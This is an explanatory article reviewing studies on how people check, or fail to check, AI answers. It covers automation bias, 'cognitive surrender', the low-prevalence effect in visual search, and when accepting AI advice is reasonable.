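Suppose an undetected error would waste an hour and a five-minute check catches 60% of errors. If 20% of answers are wrong, checking an answer saves about seven minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If 2% are wrong, it saves about 43 seconds.

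Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with simulated AI advice. How often people accepted wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze, how hard the explanation was to follow and the pay. The people in the US survey who said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI seem to make a similar calculation.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI described how they decide what to check. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some skipped checks deliberately, while others realised only later that they had skipped them. One realised this after discovering that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

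The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed.

When participants failed, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save effort should be less sure that the code is right, unless they think the agent is very reliable. Many participants apparently thought they had checked enough.

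### What "cognitive surrender" adds

Many psychologists distinguish fast intuition, or System 1, from slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no deliberation and may come to regard the reasoning as their own. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from offloading a task to a tool such as a calculator, where the person's own reasoning stays active. They regard automation bias as a narrower idea that covers specific errors people make when following automated tools.

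The concept adds a claim about what happens in a person's mind, but the experiments mainly recorded whether people consulted the assistant, followed it and were right, and how confident they were. Someone who thought hard and found the explanation convincing would produce the same data as someone who didn't think at all.

The personality results fit deference to a trusted source at least as well as they fit a lack of thought. If surrender means avoiding thought, people who enjoy effortful thinking should follow the assistant less often. They did consult it less often in the first study. But among people who consulted it, enjoyment of thinking did not reliably predict who followed its advice in either of the first two studies, while trust in AI did in both.

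Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show that AI advice can change whether people think they know enough to answer, as well as which answer they choose. Studies of automation bias usually do not measure the first effect. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the film questions, compared with 3% among those who could ask for AI advice. In another, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. Participants may still have considered the advice and believed it, so for now "cognitive surrender" is better understood as a hypothesis about why people follow wrong advice than as an effect distinct from automation bias.

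### Do people miss rare errors more often?

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for target objects in images somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing end each search sooner.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for tools among other objects. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous response.

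| Images with a target | Miss rate, no corrections | False alarm rate, no corrections | Sensitivity, d′ | Miss rate, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 10% |

The d′ values, calculated here from the average rates without corrections, are almost identical. People remained about as good at telling the images apart but became more reluctant to report a target. Many misses were also hasty keypresses, which participants noticed and corrected if they could.

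In experiments with dashboard-camera videos, people missed rare road hazards more than twice as often as common ones, and the effect persisted when they could correct their responses. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that the effect was much smaller when participants received no feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that people's attention drifts away from the search.

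Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity.

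The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts if AI becomes accurate enough. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by mixing the same wrong answers with many or few correct ones and comparing detection rates. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied the number of errors people saw, but measured their willingness to use the tool. In an experiment described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect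 advice from AI*, participants noticed and reacted when an AI system began to make more errors, which suggests that people adjust to the error rate.

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have made them less careful. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants did about as well overall after a visible failure as before one (40% compared with 39%). Everyone also faced the same proportion of errors, so the experiment tested the effect of a recent failure, not the effect of errors being rare.

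Results from visual search may not transfer to text. Searchers make hundreds of decisions seconds apart, while someone reading an answer can reread it. Haste is therefore less likely to explain missed errors in text, though boredom and a justified expectation that the answer is right could still contribute.

Even if rare errors are harder to catch, a more accurate model will usually leave fewer undetected errors. At Wolfe's miss rates, people would miss 3.5 targets per 100 images when half the images contain a target, and 0.3 when 1% do. If readers already miss half of a model's errors, their miss rate can at most double, so cutting the number of errors by more than half must reduce the number they miss. The greater risk is that an organisation overestimates how reliably readers catch errors. It might assume a miss rate of 7%, measured when errors were frequent, when the rate for rare errors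 could be 30%.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

The accounts lead to different predictions about time, rewards and prompts. More time to think will not help readers who lack the necessary knowledge. Readers who have the knowledge but do not use it should detect more errors with a reward or a prompt.

The effect of rewards broadly fits this distinction. Rewards with feedback doubled detection in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which many people can solve if they try. Most answers about film details, which people cannot work out by thinking harder, stayed wrong even when money was at stake. Half of the participants in Recchia's conversation experiment knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy on questions about law, medicine and Lojban. However, the bonus depended on whether the model they had talked to did better on similar questions later,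 when it imitated their questioning, so it gave them only an indirect reason to get their own answers right.

Extra time can help when readers lack a fact that is easy to look up, such as a car's cargo space. It may not help with a legal question, because readers also have to apply what they find.

Prompts also work better when they show people where to look. TRR 318 reports that telling people to be sceptical of every piece of AI advice had hardly any effect on how they used it. When Kamas's students searched for distortions in general, they detected more of them but also raised more false alarms, while putting the critical word in capitals improved their sensitivity. In the car experiment, highlights similarly led people to ask more follow-up questions about wrong figures than about right ones.

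Researchers could use Kamas's method to tell whether people who accept a wrong model answer lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. After someone accepts the answer, they could ask that person about the fact directly. If the physicians in Biro's study could name the signs of ketoacidosis when asked, this would suggest that they left the reply uncorrected because they did not use what they knew. A reminder to read carefully would do little good if they did not know the signs.

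### When accepting an answer is reasonable

Shaw and Nave note that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". A person who cannot tell which of a model's answers are wrong does best by accepting them all, provided the model is right more often than the person is. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people with an assistant that was set to be wrong half of the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it.

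Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know how bad the advice was. They may have trusted it because they had used better chatbots, in which case their mistake was reasonable. Experiments in which half of the answers are wrong have the same limitation. They can measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but a high miss rate does not show that people are foolish to trust a model that is right 95% of the time.

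Experiments in which half the answers are wrong are more directly relevant to whether acceptance is reasonable when participants can learn the error rate. Shaw and Nave's participants with rewards and feedback could learn it, but they still followed 58% of the wrong answers. However, they had only a few puzzles to learn from, and the assistant was sometimes more reliable than their own intuition. These experiments are also relevant to real tasks on which a model is wrong about half the time, and to cases where a quick check would prevent a serious mistake, because in those cases a good record on other questions is a poor reason to skip the check.

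The argument is weaker for people whose job is to catch errors. A traveller who accepts a chatbot's usually reliable advice saves time and takes a small risk. A doctor who signs every AI-drafted note because most are correct also saves time, but patients have no more protection than if nobody had reviewed the notes.
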